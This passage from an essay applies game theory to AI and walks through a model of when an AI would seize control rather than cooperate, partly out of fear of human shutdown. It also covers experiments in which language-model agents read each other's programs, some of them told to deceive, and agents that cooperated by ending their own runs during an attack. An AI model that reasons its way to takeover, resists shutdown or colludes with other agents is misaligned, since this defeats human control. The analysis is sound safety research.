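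Saklakov concludes that peace can be an equilibrium only if the AI would lose by seizing control. If it would gain, or even break even, humans who understood this would try to shut it down first. The AI would expect them to, which would give it another reason to seize control. Humans might also attack an AI that had no wish to fight, if they couldn't tell that it was harmless. Saklakov notes that checking whether a complex AI would lose by seizing control could require an impractical amount of computation.

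The numbers depend on the assumption that a takeover always succeeds. If a failed attempt led to immediate shutdown, the AI in the first example would need at least a 51% chance of success, even if the attempt had no other downside. Security measures that keep the chance well below that would preserve peace in the model without changing the AI's goals.

Saklakov also treats the chance of shutdown as fixed, though he acknowledges that an AI expecting an attack would have more reason to fight. If humans never shut the AI down, it would get 100 units by cooperating and at most 99 by seizing control. With a takeover cost of 10, it would tolerate a shutdown risk of up to about 0.12% per period. Much of the AI's motive to seize control in this model comes from the humans' fear of it, just as much of the motive to attack in an assurance game comes from rivals' fear of each other. But giving up the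 off switch would be reckless if the AI had some other reason to take over, such as wanting resources that people were using.

### Language models that read each other's programs

Today's language models can read and write programs, though they don't choose their actions by searching for proofs. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) began by testing whether models understand the programs they read. Their benchmark contains 239 programs for playing a repeated prisoner's dilemma. A model reads a program and predicts whether that program will cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates.

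The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 87.6% of the time. When the researchers replaced nearly all the names in the code with meaningless strings, it was still right 84.2% of the time, so it wasn't just recognizing labels such as "tit for tat". Models did significantly worse on programs that made some choices at random.

AI systems can read each other's programs imperfectly and still do better by cooperating. Suppose each side in the one-shot game pauses only if it judges the other's program to be cooperative, and each judgment is independently correct with probability a. Two cooperative programs then average 1 + 2a each, while a program that always races averages 4 − 3a against a cooperative one, so cooperating is better if a is above 60%. An accuracy of 88% would be more than enough if the mistakes were random, but a real opponent could write its program to cause mistakes.

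In Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's second experiment, agents running on the Chinese model Kimi K2 wrote programs to play against each other, saw the opponent's code and results, and then rewrote their own. Each pairing had ten separate runs of ten such rounds. Some agents had instructions to maximize their score honestly, some to deceive where it helped, and some simply to maximize their score. They played the repeated prisoner's dilemma and the Coin Game, in which players move around a grid and can take each other's coins.

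Deceptive agents did not do much better than their opponents, and they exploited the honest ones only moderately. In a simulation where types with higher average scores spread, a population of honest agents could last in the prisoner's dilemma, and so could a population of deceptive ones. In the Coin Game, the agents that simply maximized their score took over completely.

This is modest evidence that models can cooperate by reading code. Their programs examined the opponent's code most in the first round and much less in later rounds, when the agents could respond to earlier play. Repeated play may therefore explain much of the cooperation. The models had also probably seen good strategies for the prisoner's dilemma in training, since it is a standard textbook subject. All the agents in the second experiment ran on one model, and no game had more than two players.

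### How far the theory applies to today's models

The theory assumes that a short, readable program completely determines what a player does. A language model's behavior comes instead from billions of numbers that nobody can read like a program, and proving how it will act in an important negotiation is far beyond current methods. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner avoided this problem by having each model write a simple program that played for it. Companies or governments could do the same, but only for decisions they were willing to leave to the program.

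Copies of a model might cooperate without inspecting each other, because they tend to reason alike. Barasz and colleagues trace this idea to the 1960s. If a copy is certain that the other will reach the same conclusion, it can expect a payoff of 3 from pausing and 1 from racing. If the two choices match with probability q, pausing averages 3q and racing averages 4 − 3q, so pausing looks better when q is above two-thirds. Many decision theorists reject this reasoning because one copy's choice doesn't cause the other's. Rival companies also use different models, and copies of the same model may behave differently when they work for different clients.

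Duclaux and colleagues mention that when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, some agents cooperated unexpectedly by ending their own runs to get information for others. This shows that current AI systems sometimes make sacrifices for one another. But the agents may have shared a goal. If so, they weren't in a prisoner's dilemma, and their behavior is poor evidence that AIs working for rivals would do the same.

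Today's models also can't make lasting commitments, because their owners can retrain them, change their instructions or switch them off. This makes a permanent commitment race less likely for now, but it also means that a rival who has read a model's program still has to trust the company not to replace it later.
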